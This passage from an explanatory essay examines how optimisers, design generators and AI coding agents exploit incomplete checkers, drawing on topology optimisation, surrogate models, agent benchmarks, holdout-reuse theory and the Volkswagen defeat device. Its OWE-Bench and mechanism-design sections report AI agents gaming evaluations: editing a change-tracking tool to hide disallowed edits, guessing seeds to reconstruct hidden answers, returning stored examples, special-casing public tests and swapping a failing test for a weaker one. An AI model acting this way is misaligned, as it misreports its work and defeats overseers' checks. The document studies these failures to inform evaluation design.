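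Impossible requests are not especially rare in design either. A client may set a budget before anyone knows what a compliant frame will cost, or an architect may fix a column spacing that the ground can't support. A generator should then report that it found no acceptable design. ImpossibleBench tests whether a coding model will do the equivalent. Giving models an explicit way to report an impossible task had a large effect, which suggests that a design generator should have one too.

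The rates are less useful for describing any particular model, because they change too much with the instructions and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Developers now run similar tests, but these can also go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a set of impossible coding tasks, and the company later had to correct its published results for those tasks.

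Studies other than ImpossibleBench found false passes on ordinary tasks. The repair tools patched real programs, using the tests that came with them, and most of the patches that passed were wrong. In Rajan's DeepSWE sample, only 0.9% of the language models' passing patches were confirmed as wrong. Together these results suggest that false passes are common when the generator is weak or has no honest way to pass, and otherwise fairly rare unless something rewards them.

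### What carries over to buildings

The program repair results transfer most directly to design generators because they depend only on a search, an incomplete checker and few compliant candidates. Deleting an untested feature is also much like leaving out the steel that resists diagonal wind when the checker never tests for it.

A concrete frame cannot detect a test and change its behaviour, as a program can. A design generator can therefore special-case a frame only by making it strong under the loads that the checker applies and weak under others. This is harder to spot than special-casing in code. A reviewer who sees a patch that checks for a test file's name knows at once that something is wrong, but a frame with slightly thin corner columns looks like an economical design.

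Tampering should be easier to prevent in building design, because a frame is a set of dimensions and materials, not a program that runs on the checker's computer. The PHP patches could crash their checker only because the checker was running on the patched program. A design generator without access to the checker's files can't edit the rules, but it may still write the data the checker reads, such as the recorded width of a parking space.

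Buildings also have safety factors, which programs usually lack. A frame designed to carry 1.5 times its expected load can survive a moderate error in the checker. But a safety factor can't make up for a load that the checker leaves out.

Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating in ImpossibleBench, but a building authority can only partly do the same. Designers need to know the law they must follow, so the authority can't keep the building code secret. It could keep some test conditions private, such as which wind directions or earthquake records the checker applies to a particular frame.

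## Evidence from the design of structures, machine parts and circuits

Structural engineers met this problem long before coding models existed, in topology optimisation, a method for deciding where to put material in a part. An engineer sets the loads, supports and total amount of material, and divides the available space into a grid of small squares. The optimiser fills some squares and empties others to make the part as stiff as possible, using a finite-element program to calculate the stiffness of each version.

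### Checkerboards in topology optimisation

Many early designs contained checkerboards, in which the solid squares touch only at their corners. A real part would bend or break at those corners under very little load. In *Checkerboard patterns in layout optimization*, Díaz and Sigmund (1995) traced the patterns to the finite-element calculation, which greatly overestimates the stiffness of a checkerboard on a grid of simple four-cornered elements.

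An element of this kind tracks movement only at its four corners and uses a smooth formula to estimate movement everywhere else. Two solid squares that meet at a corner share that point, so the program calculates force as passing between them through a connection of zero width. In a real material, the area around the point would stretch sharply, but the formula is too simple to represent this.

The error always has the same sign. Let the flexibility of a part be the load multiplied by the distance the load moves. *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator* (2017) gives a standard result for a broad class of problems:

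true flexibility = calculated flexibility + (size of the calculation's error)².

The last term can't be negative, so the program never overestimates flexibility. An optimiser can lower the calculated flexibility by making the part stiffer or by making the error larger. Suppose part A has a true flexibility of 10 and a squared error of 1, so its calculated flexibility is 9. Part B has a true flexibility of 14 and a squared error of 6, so its calculated flexibility is 8. The optimiser selects part B, although it is 40% more flexible than part A. The optimiser makes whatever change lowers the calculated value, and nothing in it represents or targets the error.

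Refining the grid exposes the mistake only slowly. *Regularization of topology optimization problem by the FEM a posteriori error estimator* (2017) describes a checkerboard designed on a grid of 8,192 elements and then re-analysed, unchanged, on grids with up to 256 times as many. The calculated score got worse as the grid got finer, as it should, but the estimated error hardly fell, because the many corner contacts make the calculation converge very slowly. An engineer who refined the grid once and saw a modest change could wrongly conclude that the design was sound.

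The standard fixes either restrict the designs or improve the calculation. A filter averages each square's density, or the value the optimiser uses to update that density, with those of its neighbours. This suppresses sharp alternation between solid and empty squares. *Modular-topology optimization of structures and mechanisms with free material design and clustering* (2021) gives two alternatives: elements that can represent more complicated movement, and a finer grid for the analysis than for the design. Changing the shape of the elements also works. *HoneyTop90* (2022) compares square and hexagonal elements on the same beam, without a filter. Checkerboards appear only in the designs on squares, because hexagons that touch always share a whole edge.

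These cures are well established. Sigmund and Petersson surveyed them in 1998 in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, and *Numerical analysis of the SIMP model for the topology optimization problem* (2022) explains that suitable restrictions guarantee checkerboards disappear as the grid gets finer. Checkerboards are easy to see in a drawing, so engineers knew what to look for.

### Evolved designs that exploit a simulator

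Evolutionary searches find other kinds of errors. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects researchers' accounts of them. In one, an evolutionary algorithm designed controllers to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and the simulator penalised large forces on the aircraft. Some controllers braked so violently that the force value overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which gave them a perfect score.

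In another case, an algorithm designed a system of lenses with the right optical properties, but one of the lenses was 20 metres thick. The algorithm could do this because a rule was missing, while the braking controller relied on a bug in the checker. Researchers remember such cases because they are striking, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are. But it confirms that a search can find both kinds of error without a model of its checker.

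### Searching against a learned simulator

A full physical simulation can take hours, so engineers often train a neural network, called a surrogate, to imitate the simulator. They then search for designs that score well on the surrogate. The surrogate acts as a checker, and its errors tend to be largest for designs unlike its training examples.

Let u be the response an engineer wants, F(a) the simulator's result for design a, and S(a) the surrogate's prediction. The design's real miss is then

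F(a) − u = [S(a) − u] + [F(a) − S(a)].

The search makes the first bracket small but does nothing to keep the second one small. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025) use a similar equation in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* to explain why such searches often fail. They trained a surrogate on 6,000 examples of fluid flowing through a porous material, then searched for a material that would produce a given pressure pattern.

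When the search started from a random material, the relative error in the pressure was 0.876, nearly as large as the pressure itself. Starting from the output of a trained generator reduced the error to 0.134, and confining the whole search to materials that resembled the training examples reduced it to 0.023. In an easier version, where the material could have only two levels of permeability, the error was 0.052 even from a random start. Yang and colleagues do not report the surrogate's own predictions for these designs, so some of the large error may come from searches that got stuck rather than exploited the surrogate.

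*HFORD* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the design of tiny coils for high-frequency chips and calls it the "optimization illusion". An optimiser can find a coil that the surrogate predicts will meet its target almost exactly, but that misses the target in a full electromagnetic simulation. This can happen even if the surrogate was accurate on held-out test designs. In the paper's illustration, the predicted and simulated curves of a coil's quality have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the target. Song and colleagues note that the problem occurs especially near the limits of achievable performance, where an engineer looking for the best coil will search.

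The gap is not always large. In *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion*, Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues (2026) trained models to design laser pulses that compress a small pellet of fusion fuel. Each model takes a desired result, such as an energy yield, and proposes a pulse to produce it. They used a surrogate built from a million simulations to guide the training, then ran the pulses from their two best models through the actual simulator.

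| Design model | Average miss predicted by the surrogate | Average miss in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 1.93% | 2.07% |
| LSTM (a network that writes the pulse step by step) | 1.65% | 2.01% |

In the simulator, both models' pulses worked almost as well as predicted, though the LSTM lost most of its apparent lead. Two features of the method probably kept the gap small, and neither applies to an optimiser looking for the cheapest possible frame. First, the models learned to copy simulated pulses before the surrogate influenced them, so their proposals stayed close to the surrogate's training examples. Second, the desired results came from pulses already in the test data, so the models never had to search for a record performance.

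### Engineering agents on cases they have not seen

Language models can now carry out engineering projects that take many hours, including writing and running their own tests. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) measured how sound the results are. It gave 14 models 26 tasks in software, physical engineering, machine learning and scientific computing, with 4 to 18 hours for each task. Every model tried every task eight times, for a total of 2,912 trials.

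The model can test its work on provided cases, but its final score comes from hidden cases that it can't inspect or query. A separate offline grader scores the finished files with its own clean copy of the checking code. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is the estimated best achievable result. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average, 54.6.

On 21 of the tasks, Cole and colleagues could also use the same formula to score the finished work on the provided cases. These scores averaged 17.6 points higher than the scores on hidden cases. In physical engineering, the gap was 13.0 points.

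| Physical engineering task | How the hidden cases relate to the provided ones | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | Same kind of case | 3.1 |
| Model of a part from a 3D scan | The provided cases come with answers | 10.3 |
| Electric aircraft | Different by design | 13.2 |
| Adjustable model of a part from drawings | The provided cases come with answers | 19.2 |
| Model of a machined part from drawings | The provided cases come with answers | 19.3 |

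In the last of these tasks, the model writes a program that turns drawings into three-dimensional models. The best attempt by Gemini 4 Argon rebuilt two example parts perfectly. On hidden parts of the same kinds, it scored 0.14 out of 1 for a flange and 0 for a bracket, because it missed details that were not in the examples.

The concrete-building task is similar to the office-frame task. The model improves a procedure for sizing columns and beams, and the grader applies the procedure to ten hidden buildings of 6 to 20 storeys. A design scores only if it passes structural and detailing checks based on the Brazilian concrete code, and cheaper passing designs score higher.

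The gap of 3.1 points is encouraging but may understate the overfitting (tuning to the provided cases that doesn't carry over to new ones). Hidden buildings can be easier or harder than provided ones, so Cole and colleagues compared six models with the best-known designs for the same buildings. The models' scores dropped 10.7 points more from provided to hidden buildings than the best-known designs' scores did (interval 1.9 to 18.7). About half of this extra drop was related to building size, which counts for more among the hidden buildings.

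A small gap shows that a procedure works on new buildings as judged by the same checker, but not that the buildings are safe. The grader applies the same structural checks to the provided and hidden buildings, so a procedure that exploits a blind spot in those checks would score well on both.

The gap can be large even when the hidden cases are of the same kind as the provided examples. It was at most 3.1 points on five of the nine tasks with such cases, but 54.3 points on a task to shorten a database script. Hidden cases of the same kind can still include conditions that the provided examples never test.

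### Visible scores still help with choosing

A visible score can be too high and still rank designs usefully. For each model and task, Cole and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one of the eight attempts. On average, a random attempt scored 25.8 on the hidden cases, the attempt with the best score on the provided cases scored 32.2, and the attempt that did best on the hidden cases scored 38.0. Choosing by the visible score, the one on the provided cases, therefore achieved 52% of the possible gain over a random choice. On the concrete task it achieved 74%, and it also beat a random choice on 16 new buildings.

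The visible score was a worse guide where it was more inflated. On the software tasks, it captured only 34% of the possible gain, and about one attempt in seven passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases. On a task to detect faults in machine bearings, every attempt scored perfectly on the provided data, so the score could not distinguish between them.

These results are consistent with the calculation in which a search over 10,000 accepted frames almost always returns a violator, because choosing among eight attempts is a much weaker search. A model also revises its work many times within each attempt, but within the range tested, more work usually raised the average score on the hidden cases. Claude Fable 5.2's score on those cases rose from 34.1 with a quarter of the time limit to 54.6 with all of it. However, some models continued past their best aircraft design and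 submitted a worse one.

### Why more self-checking did not help

The models tested their work extensively, but the tests led them to overestimate their scores. When Cole and colleagues asked each model to predict its hidden scores from the logs of its own runs, the predictions were 21 points too high on average.

Cole and colleagues then tried asking for more validation. They took 192 finished solutions to the concrete task and a software task and gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each solution. They did this twice per solution, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to compare every change with the original on the provided cases. With the comparison instruction, the models returned the original unchanged in 18% of runs, up from 3% with the neutral one. The hidden scores did not improve, with a difference of −0.1 points (interval −1.8 to 1.7).

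The new tests checked the same things as the old ones. In 80 of the 92 runs that ended with a worse solution, the score on the provided cases had stayed the same or risen. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would have accepted most of these changes.

Self-checks can still help. Most programs for rebuilding machined parts compare their result with the drawing or scan and correct it. When Cole and colleagues disabled these comparisons in GPT-6.1 Sol's programs, the hidden scores fell by 26 points and the scores on the provided parts fell by 47. The checks therefore improved the programs but also made them look even better than they were.

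Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, found similar gaps in tests of machines with moving parts. They asked language models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, such as clamps, locks and alarm clocks, and evaluated the finished designs separately in simulation. When the models used a simulator and tests of their own choosing, GPT-6 Astra produced 8 working mechanisms and Grok 4.6 produced 10. When the models used a system that tested every required function and explained each failure, they produced 22 and 19 respectively.

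In one failure, GPT-6 Astra tested a clock's timekeeping and its alarm separately but never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm in sequence. One of the clock's wheels overlapped the alarm lever. In another failure, Grok ran into a numerical error while testing a ratchet screwdriver under load and replaced the test with a shorter one, which passed but left out the screwdriver's required functions.

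The rise from 8 to 22 somewhat overstates the general benefit of better testing, because the system used the same test templates during design as in the final evaluation. The models could therefore tailor their designs to the final tests.

### Overfitting and deliberate gaming

A review of all 2,912 trials in OWE-Bench found attempts to gain score without doing the intended work in 38 of them (1.3%). Language models did the review, and people checked each finding by hand. They counted an attempt only if the tested model's commands made its purpose clear.

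Some of these attempts were tampering. Inkling edited the tool that collects code changes so that it would hide changes the model was not allowed to make. The edit had no effect because the grader used its own copy of the code. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct the hidden answers by guessing the random seeds used to generate them. In ten other trials, a program that should have rebuilt a part from its drawings returned stored copies or pieces of the public examples. Eight of the 38 attempts earned some score. Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points.

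Even if each of the 38 trials with deliberate gaming had scored a full 100 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones, they would together account for less than 2 points of the 17.6-point gap. The rest must come from other causes, such as ordinary overfitting and hidden cases that are harder or different by design.

Gaming and overfitting are hard to tell apart in practice. Two models worked on speeding up MicroPython, a small version of the Python language. Gemini 4 Argon wrote special code for particular functions in the public test programs, and the reviewers counted this as an exploit attempt. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote shortcuts that sped up individual practice programs, which Cole and colleagues describe as a failure to test more widely. Both approaches are special-casing, whatever their purpose, because they make a program faster mainly on known cases.

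Tampering with the grader and failing on hidden cases need different remedies. Isolating the grader stopped every attempt to tamper with it but did not make a bracket program work on new brackets. Searching logs for suspicious commands would also miss most of the work that failed on hidden cases, because that work came from attempts to do the task as the models interpreted it.

### Buildings tested with unseen earthquakes and winds

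Jiang and colleagues applied a similar test to whole buildings. During the search, their physics engine checks each design under the loads that the building code prescribes. After the search, they simulate how the building moves over time in a recorded earthquake and in recorded wind. These two checks set limits on sway and, for buildings above 150 metres, on acceleration. A third check applies the clear-span clause, which the engine did not apply during the search.

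The main results cover 130 buildings that require a choice of structural layout. Jiang and colleagues ran the system three times on each building with each of four language models.

| Language model | Accepted during the search | Passed the earthquake check | Passed the wind check | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.28% | 60.77% | 70.00% | 35.64% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 77.44% | 58.21% | 68.72% | 23.59% |
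| GLM 5.2 Fast | 76.92% | 59.23% | 66.92% | 27.18% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.08% | 61.54% | 71.03% | 28.21% |

With DeepSeek, at least a third of the accepted designs failed the earthquake check, and 61% failed at least one of the three later checks. An owner who looked only at the engine's results would have greatly overestimated how many buildings were ready.

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that the earthquake and wind results barely change from one language model to another, and they attribute this to the engine's control over acceptance. But DeepSeek's acceptance rate was 14 percentage points higher than GLM's, while its share of designs that passed the earthquake check was only 1.5 points higher, so most of the extra acceptances brought no extra resistance to earthquakes.

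A failure is not necessarily Goodhart exploitation. The building code replaces a real earthquake with simplified loads, and an engineer's frame might also satisfy those loads but fail under a particular earthquake record. To estimate how many failures come from exploitation, we would need the failure rate of engineers' designs for the same buildings, which Jiang and colleagues do not report.

On 59 buildings where adjusting member sizes is enough, the system with a language model and several plain searches without one each found accepted designs for 98.31% of the buildings. Of the language model's accepted designs, 72.41% passed the wind check, while the plain searches' pass rates ranged from 18.97% to 31.03%. The language model's designs used 5.66% more concrete than those from an exhaustive search of member sizes. We would expect this if a more thorough search for savings uses up the margin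 that protects against untested conditions. But the language model also chose different layouts, so the extra concrete may not be the main reason for their higher pass rate.

The clear-span clause gives firmer evidence because Jiang and colleagues changed only the search. When they built the clause into the search, the engine's acceptance rate fell from 91.28% to 61.54%, but the share of designs that passed every check rose from 35.64% to 45.38%, and the average design used about 10% less concrete. Many of the earlier acceptances had depended on breaking the clause, so comparing the two versions by acceptance rate would have favored the worse one.

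Jiang and colleagues also replaced the engine with a language model as judge, on 60 mostly difficult buildings. The judge had the building's description, the limits in the code and the dimensions of the design, but no simulation results. The system reported success on 49.44% of attempts, but only 20.56% of attempts passed the engine's check, so 58.43% of the judge's acceptances were false. With a stronger judge, the false share was similar, at 56.94%.

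The experiment shows that a judge can't reliably estimate the forces in a building without calculating them. This is a narrower claim than the paper's argument for a checker that fluent text can't sway. A fairer test of persuasion would be to give the judge the simulation results and check whether a designer's arguments could still change its verdict.

The later checks also have limits. They treat the structure as elastic, meaning that it springs back undamaged, and apply each earthquake or wind record in only one direction. They also use the same physical model as the search, so if that model makes the joints too stiff, a frame that depends on the mistake could pass every check. Jiang and colleagues plan to repeat the checks with an independent program.

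## Held-out checks and how feedback weakens them

Jiang and colleagues' earthquake and wind simulations exposed weak buildings because the design search had never used those simulations. A held-out check like this plays no part in generating or choosing designs, and the owner applies it only to the finished one. Strictly speaking, a check stops being held out as soon as a rejection leads to another attempt, because it then helps to choose the design. Most owners will allow another attempt, so it matters how quickly repeated attempts make the check less effective.

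### Hidden, fresh and different conditions

Suppose the code requires the office frame to withstand wind from any direction, combined with any arrangement of people and furniture on its floors. Nobody can test every combination, so the owner tests a sample. The owner can draw 200 combinations once, keep them secret, and use them for every frame, or draw a new 200 for each submission. Either way, the generator can't pass by making the frame strong only in the published test cases.

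Neither method helps if all the cases miss the same flaw. The hidden buildings in OWE-Bench, for example, had to satisfy the same structural checks as the provided ones. To find such a flaw, the owner must test a different kind of condition, as Jiang and colleagues did with recorded earthquakes.

### What hidden cases certify

A frame counts as bad here if it fails in at least a fraction d of the conditions the code covers. If the owner draws n hidden conditions at random, a bad frame passes each one with probability at most 1 − d, and all n with probability at most (1 − d)^n. With d = 5% and n = 100, that is about 0.6%.

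Suppose the generator can submit up to k frames against the same hidden conditions. The owner answers only "accepted" or "rejected", and the generator stops at the first acceptance. The generator cannot adapt to the hidden conditions, because it submits another frame only if the owner has rejected all the previous ones. We could therefore run the generator in advance, answer "rejected" every time, and write down all k frames before the owner draws any conditions. If the generator uses random numbers, we fix those in advance too.

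The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any bad frame on the list passes is therefore at most

k(1 − d)^n.

| Hidden conditions (n) | Chance that one frame passes if it fails in 5% of conditions | Upper limit for 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 4.8% | No guarantee |
| 100 | 0.59% | No guarantee |
| 200 | 0.0035% | 3.5% |
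| 300 | 0.00002% | 0.02% |

For 100 conditions and 1,000 submissions, the formula gives 5.9, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. If the owner draws a fresh 100 conditions for each of 1,000 frames that all fail in 5% of conditions, at least one frame will pass with probability 99.7%. A modest number of extra conditions restores the guarantee, since about 135 are enough to offset a thousandfold increase in submissions.

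Rare failures are much harder to catch. A frame that fails in one condition out of 1,000 has an 82% chance of passing a 200-condition check at the first attempt. By Bayes' rule, the share of accepted frames that are bad also depends on how many sound frames the generator proposes, which the formula doesn't include.

### How a list of failures destroys the guarantee

Engineers usually expect to learn why a design failed. Suppose 200 of 10,000 possible conditions are hidden, and a frame fails in 500 of the 10,000. On average, it will fail in 10 of the hidden ones. If the owner returns a list of those 10, the generator can add just enough steel to pass them. The second frame then passes all 200 hidden conditions but still fails in 490 others, or 4.9% of the total. A single report has therefore invalidated the 3.5% limit, which was supposed to cover 1,000 submissions.

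A real frame would probably improve more than this, because steel added for one wind direction also helps in nearby directions. But the hidden conditions can no longer measure how much it has improved.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general way to measure how much feedback weakens a held-out check. If the owner's answers amount to b bits of information, there are at most 2^b different sets of answers, so the generator could submit at most 2^b different frames next. The chance that this next frame is bad and passes is then at most 2^b(1 − d)^n. With d = 5% and 200 hidden conditions, 10 bits of feedback give a limit of 3.6%, while 15 bits give no guarantee. If the generator submits up to a thousand frames and stops at the first acceptance, the answers can form only 1,001 different records, or about 10 bits. A single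 list of which of the 200 conditions a frame failed can contain up to 200 bits.

The 3.5% limit with 200 hidden conditions depends on the generator stopping at its first acceptance. A generator that continues after an acceptance can remove one steel bar at a time and resubmit. Each answer shows whether any hidden condition requires that bar, so the final frame contains only the bars that the hidden conditions require. Even if the generator stops at its second acceptance, the number of frames it might submit rises from 1,000 to about 500,000, and the owner would need about 320 hidden conditions to keep the same limit.

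Drawing fresh conditions each time avoids this problem. Knowing which old conditions a frame failed does not help the generator predict the next random draw, so the limit k(1 − d)^n holds even if the owner reports every failure in full. When the check is a simulation and a computer can draw wind directions at random, fresh conditions take almost no extra work, so the owner has little reason to reuse a hidden set. Reuse is more tempting when conditions are scarce or expensive, as with earthquake records, handwritten tests or buildings that experts have labelled with the correct verdicts.

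### The reusable holdout

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers often have to reuse a holdout set, the hidden data on which they test a model fitted to other data. They test the model, adjust it, and test it again on the same set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrate the danger of this reuse with a simulation in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes and a random label for each data point, so no model could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst looked for attributes that seemed to correlate with the label, kept those whose correlation had the same sign in the holdout set, and combined them into a model. With 500 attributes, the model's accuracy on the holdout set was over 63%.

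Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. For the office frame, the analyst would be the generator, and the question would be what share of conditions a frame passes. The generator may use the visible conditions freely. Thresholdout handles each question about the hidden conditions as follows:

1. It computes the frame's pass rate on the visible conditions and on the hidden ones.
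2. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the visible rate, which the generator already has.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The algorithm also adds random noise to the threshold, a method borrowed from differential privacy, which is a technique for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. The noise ensures that replacing any one hidden condition would barely change the probability of any answer, so the answers can't reveal much about that condition.

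Let m be the number of questions, B the budget, τ the largest acceptable error and β the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the true value, with probability at least 1 − β, if the number of hidden conditions is at least of the order of

[ln(m/β)/τ²] × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}.

The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a holdout set can answer an enormous number of them as long as few reveal overfitting. In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to 50%. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst could still find a good model. The simulations used less noise than the proof requires, so they support the method in practice but don't test the theorem.

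Thresholdout's weakness for checking buildings is its tolerance. With a threshold of 0.04, it will usually report a perfect score for a frame that passes every visible condition but fails in 3% of the hidden ones. It is therefore better suited to comparing generators by average pass rate than to deciding whether a particular frame is safe.

### The Ladder

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, faces a similar problem. Participants submit predictions for a test set whose correct labels are secret, and a public leaderboard shows how each submission scored on part of the set. Participants can submit repeatedly and use each score to adjust the next submission.

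Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that uses only these scores. The participant submits random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions. By luck, about half will score slightly above 50%. The participant then answers each question with the majority answer among those lucky submissions. With 400 random submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, the combined submission would score about 57% by a rough calculation, although its answers to any other questions would be no better than guesses. This overestimate grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of hidden labels.

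The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's alternative, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's best score so far by a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best. It also rounds the scores it releases. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.01, a participant can see at most about 100 improvements, however many submissions they make. Most answers are therefore repeats, and the number of possible records stays small enough for the same counting argument to work. Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of

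(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

No method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log k/n), so there may be room to improve on the Ladder's guarantee. In a simulated attack with 4,000 hidden labels, Kaggle's usual scores became badly inflated, while a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin had only a small error.

The attack is a worst case. Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recalculate the leaderboard for a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. The ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, and they saw little overfitting under either method. They suggest that people often look only for a clear improvement on their previous best, which has the same effect as using the Ladder. An optimiser that responds to every small change in the score is more like the attacker than like these participants.

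The guarantee also depends on each participant having one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A design firm that submitted trial frames under 50 project names would weaken a building authority's hidden set in the same way.

### Overfitting to visible tests on SWE-bench

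*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) used a held-out check to evaluate software patches for 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one language model wrote both a patch and a test based on the description of the problem. The held-out check was the project's own tests for the finished fix, which the model did not have.

| Model | Patches that passed the visible test | Share of these that failed the hidden tests | Passed after revision | Share of these that failed the hidden tests |
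|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 21.8% | 251 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 33.0% | 198 | 35.9% |

When a patch failed the visible test, the system showed the model the test and the error logs and let it revise the patch or the test for up to 15 rounds. With these revisions, 22 more patches from each model passed the visible test, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. The revisions may not explain all of these failures, because a task on which the first patch fails is likely to be hard, as Stroebl and colleagues found with repeated attempts.

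One task concerned Django's administration pages, which displayed stored data with the wrong kind of quotation marks. The visible test contained one example. A revised patch of the kind Claude or GPT-4o wrote passed this test by converting the data directly to JSON, a standard text format. The hidden tests included data that JSON can't represent. The page should have displayed that data as ordinary Python text, but the patch displayed the placeholder for an empty value.

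Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the visible test and the logs, so that the model learned only whether its patch had passed. After revision, 14 of Claude's patches passed the visible test, but 8 of those failed the hidden tests. For GPT-4o, 16 passed and 11 of those failed. These samples are too small to show whether hiding the test and logs helped. The result does not contradict the calculation for hidden conditions, because that guarantee requires a large random sample and a single generated test may contain only one example.

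Giving the model the project's own tests for the fix worked better, but 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's still broke something else in the project.

Withholding tests from a model is more effective than showing them and asking the model to ignore them. In *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), models given the tests in their instructions passed 213 to 230 more of the 854 individual tests than models that weren't given them. When the instructions also told the models not to use the tests, they still passed 211 to 227 more.

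### A published emissions test and Volkswagen's software

For decades, car manufacturers have had to pass emissions tests that they know in detail. In the laboratory, the car stands on rollers and follows a published speed profile. The American city test, for example, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.8 kilometres at an average of 34 km/h. As Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It*, regulators publish the conditions so that an independent party can run the test openly and fairly. But publishing them also lets a manufacturer design a car to behave differently during the test.

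According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that ran their full emissions controls only during testing. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

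Contag and colleagues reconstructed the software from engine-control programs and technical documents that circulate among car enthusiasts. When the engine started under ordinary temperatures and air pressure, the program defaulted to treating the drive as a test. It then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed, using up to seven pairs of curves, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the readings fell outside every pair, the program switched the engine to its normal, dirtier settings. This method could work without identifying tests with certainty, as long as the program didn't switch too early during one.

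The violation also saved money, as in the earlier cost calculations. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine reduces NOx but produces more soot, which clogs the filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, which Contag and colleagues cite, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles under normal load, instead of the required 120,000.

Repeating the official test could not have exposed the software. The discovery followed independent work by West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from the California Air Resources Board (CARB). A week after the discovery became public, EPA (2015) told manufacturers that it might test any vehicle under any conditions that could "reasonably be expected to be encountered in normal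 operation and use". Less than six weeks later, CARB (2015) informed Volkswagen that the new testing had found evidence of another defeat device, in its 3.0-litre diesels. Volkswagen then admitted that all its American 3.0-litre diesels had contained one since 2009.

### Illegal detection and legal tuning

American law bans defeat devices, defined as any auxiliary control that makes the emissions system less effective under conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet (quoted in Contag et al.). The law allows exceptions, for example when the control is needed to protect the vehicle from damage or to start the engine. European law uses a very similar definition.

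Detecting a test is not part of the definition of a defeat device. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its NOx catalyst less often once the engine had run for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and they consider this a defeat device even though it relied only on a timer. Fiat Chrysler had earlier stated that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test.

A manufacturer can also tailor a car to the test without any such device. Suppose it chooses a catalyst just large enough for the test's gentle speeds and runs it the same way all the time. On a motorway, the catalyst is too small and emissions rise. The definition does not obviously apply, because no control has reduced the catalyst's effectiveness.

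A design generator that exploits a checker is better compared to a manufacturer that legally tunes a product to a test than to one whose product detects the test and behaves differently, because a concrete frame can't detect a test. Fines and bans on deception don't cover legal tuning. Testing under other conditions can reveal both kinds of failure, without anyone having to prove what the designer intended.

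### Europe's on-road test

Volkswagen's diesels were far from the only ones that emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. *On-Road Emissions of Euro 6d-TEMP Vehicles* (2020) reports that most diesels approved under the Euro 5 standard and an early version of Euro 6 emitted much more NOx on the road than the laboratory limit allowed. IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, measured passing cars from the roadside and found that the average Euro 5 diesel emitted five to six times the limit, and the average early Euro 6 diesel about five times. Road emissions had hardly changed from Euro 1 to Euro 5, even though regulators had repeatedly tightened the standard. These figures don't show how much of the excess came from defeat devices and how much from legal tuning.

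ICCT (2016) describes how the European Commission introduced a test with portable equipment on public roads, which it had been developing since 2007. From January 2016, manufacturers had to run the road test on new diesel models for monitoring only. The next stage set a road limit above the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The plan allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams, from September 2017, and 1.5 times, or 120 milligrams, by January 2020.

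JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that models approved with the road test emit substantially less NOx than earlier ones. TU Dresden (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from roadside measurements across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and credits the road test with finally bringing diesel cars' NOx emissions into line with requirements. Prosecutions and public anger in the same years may also have contributed. But tighter limits had done little to cut emissions on the road while the laboratory test stayed in place, so the new test is probably the main reason for the improvement.

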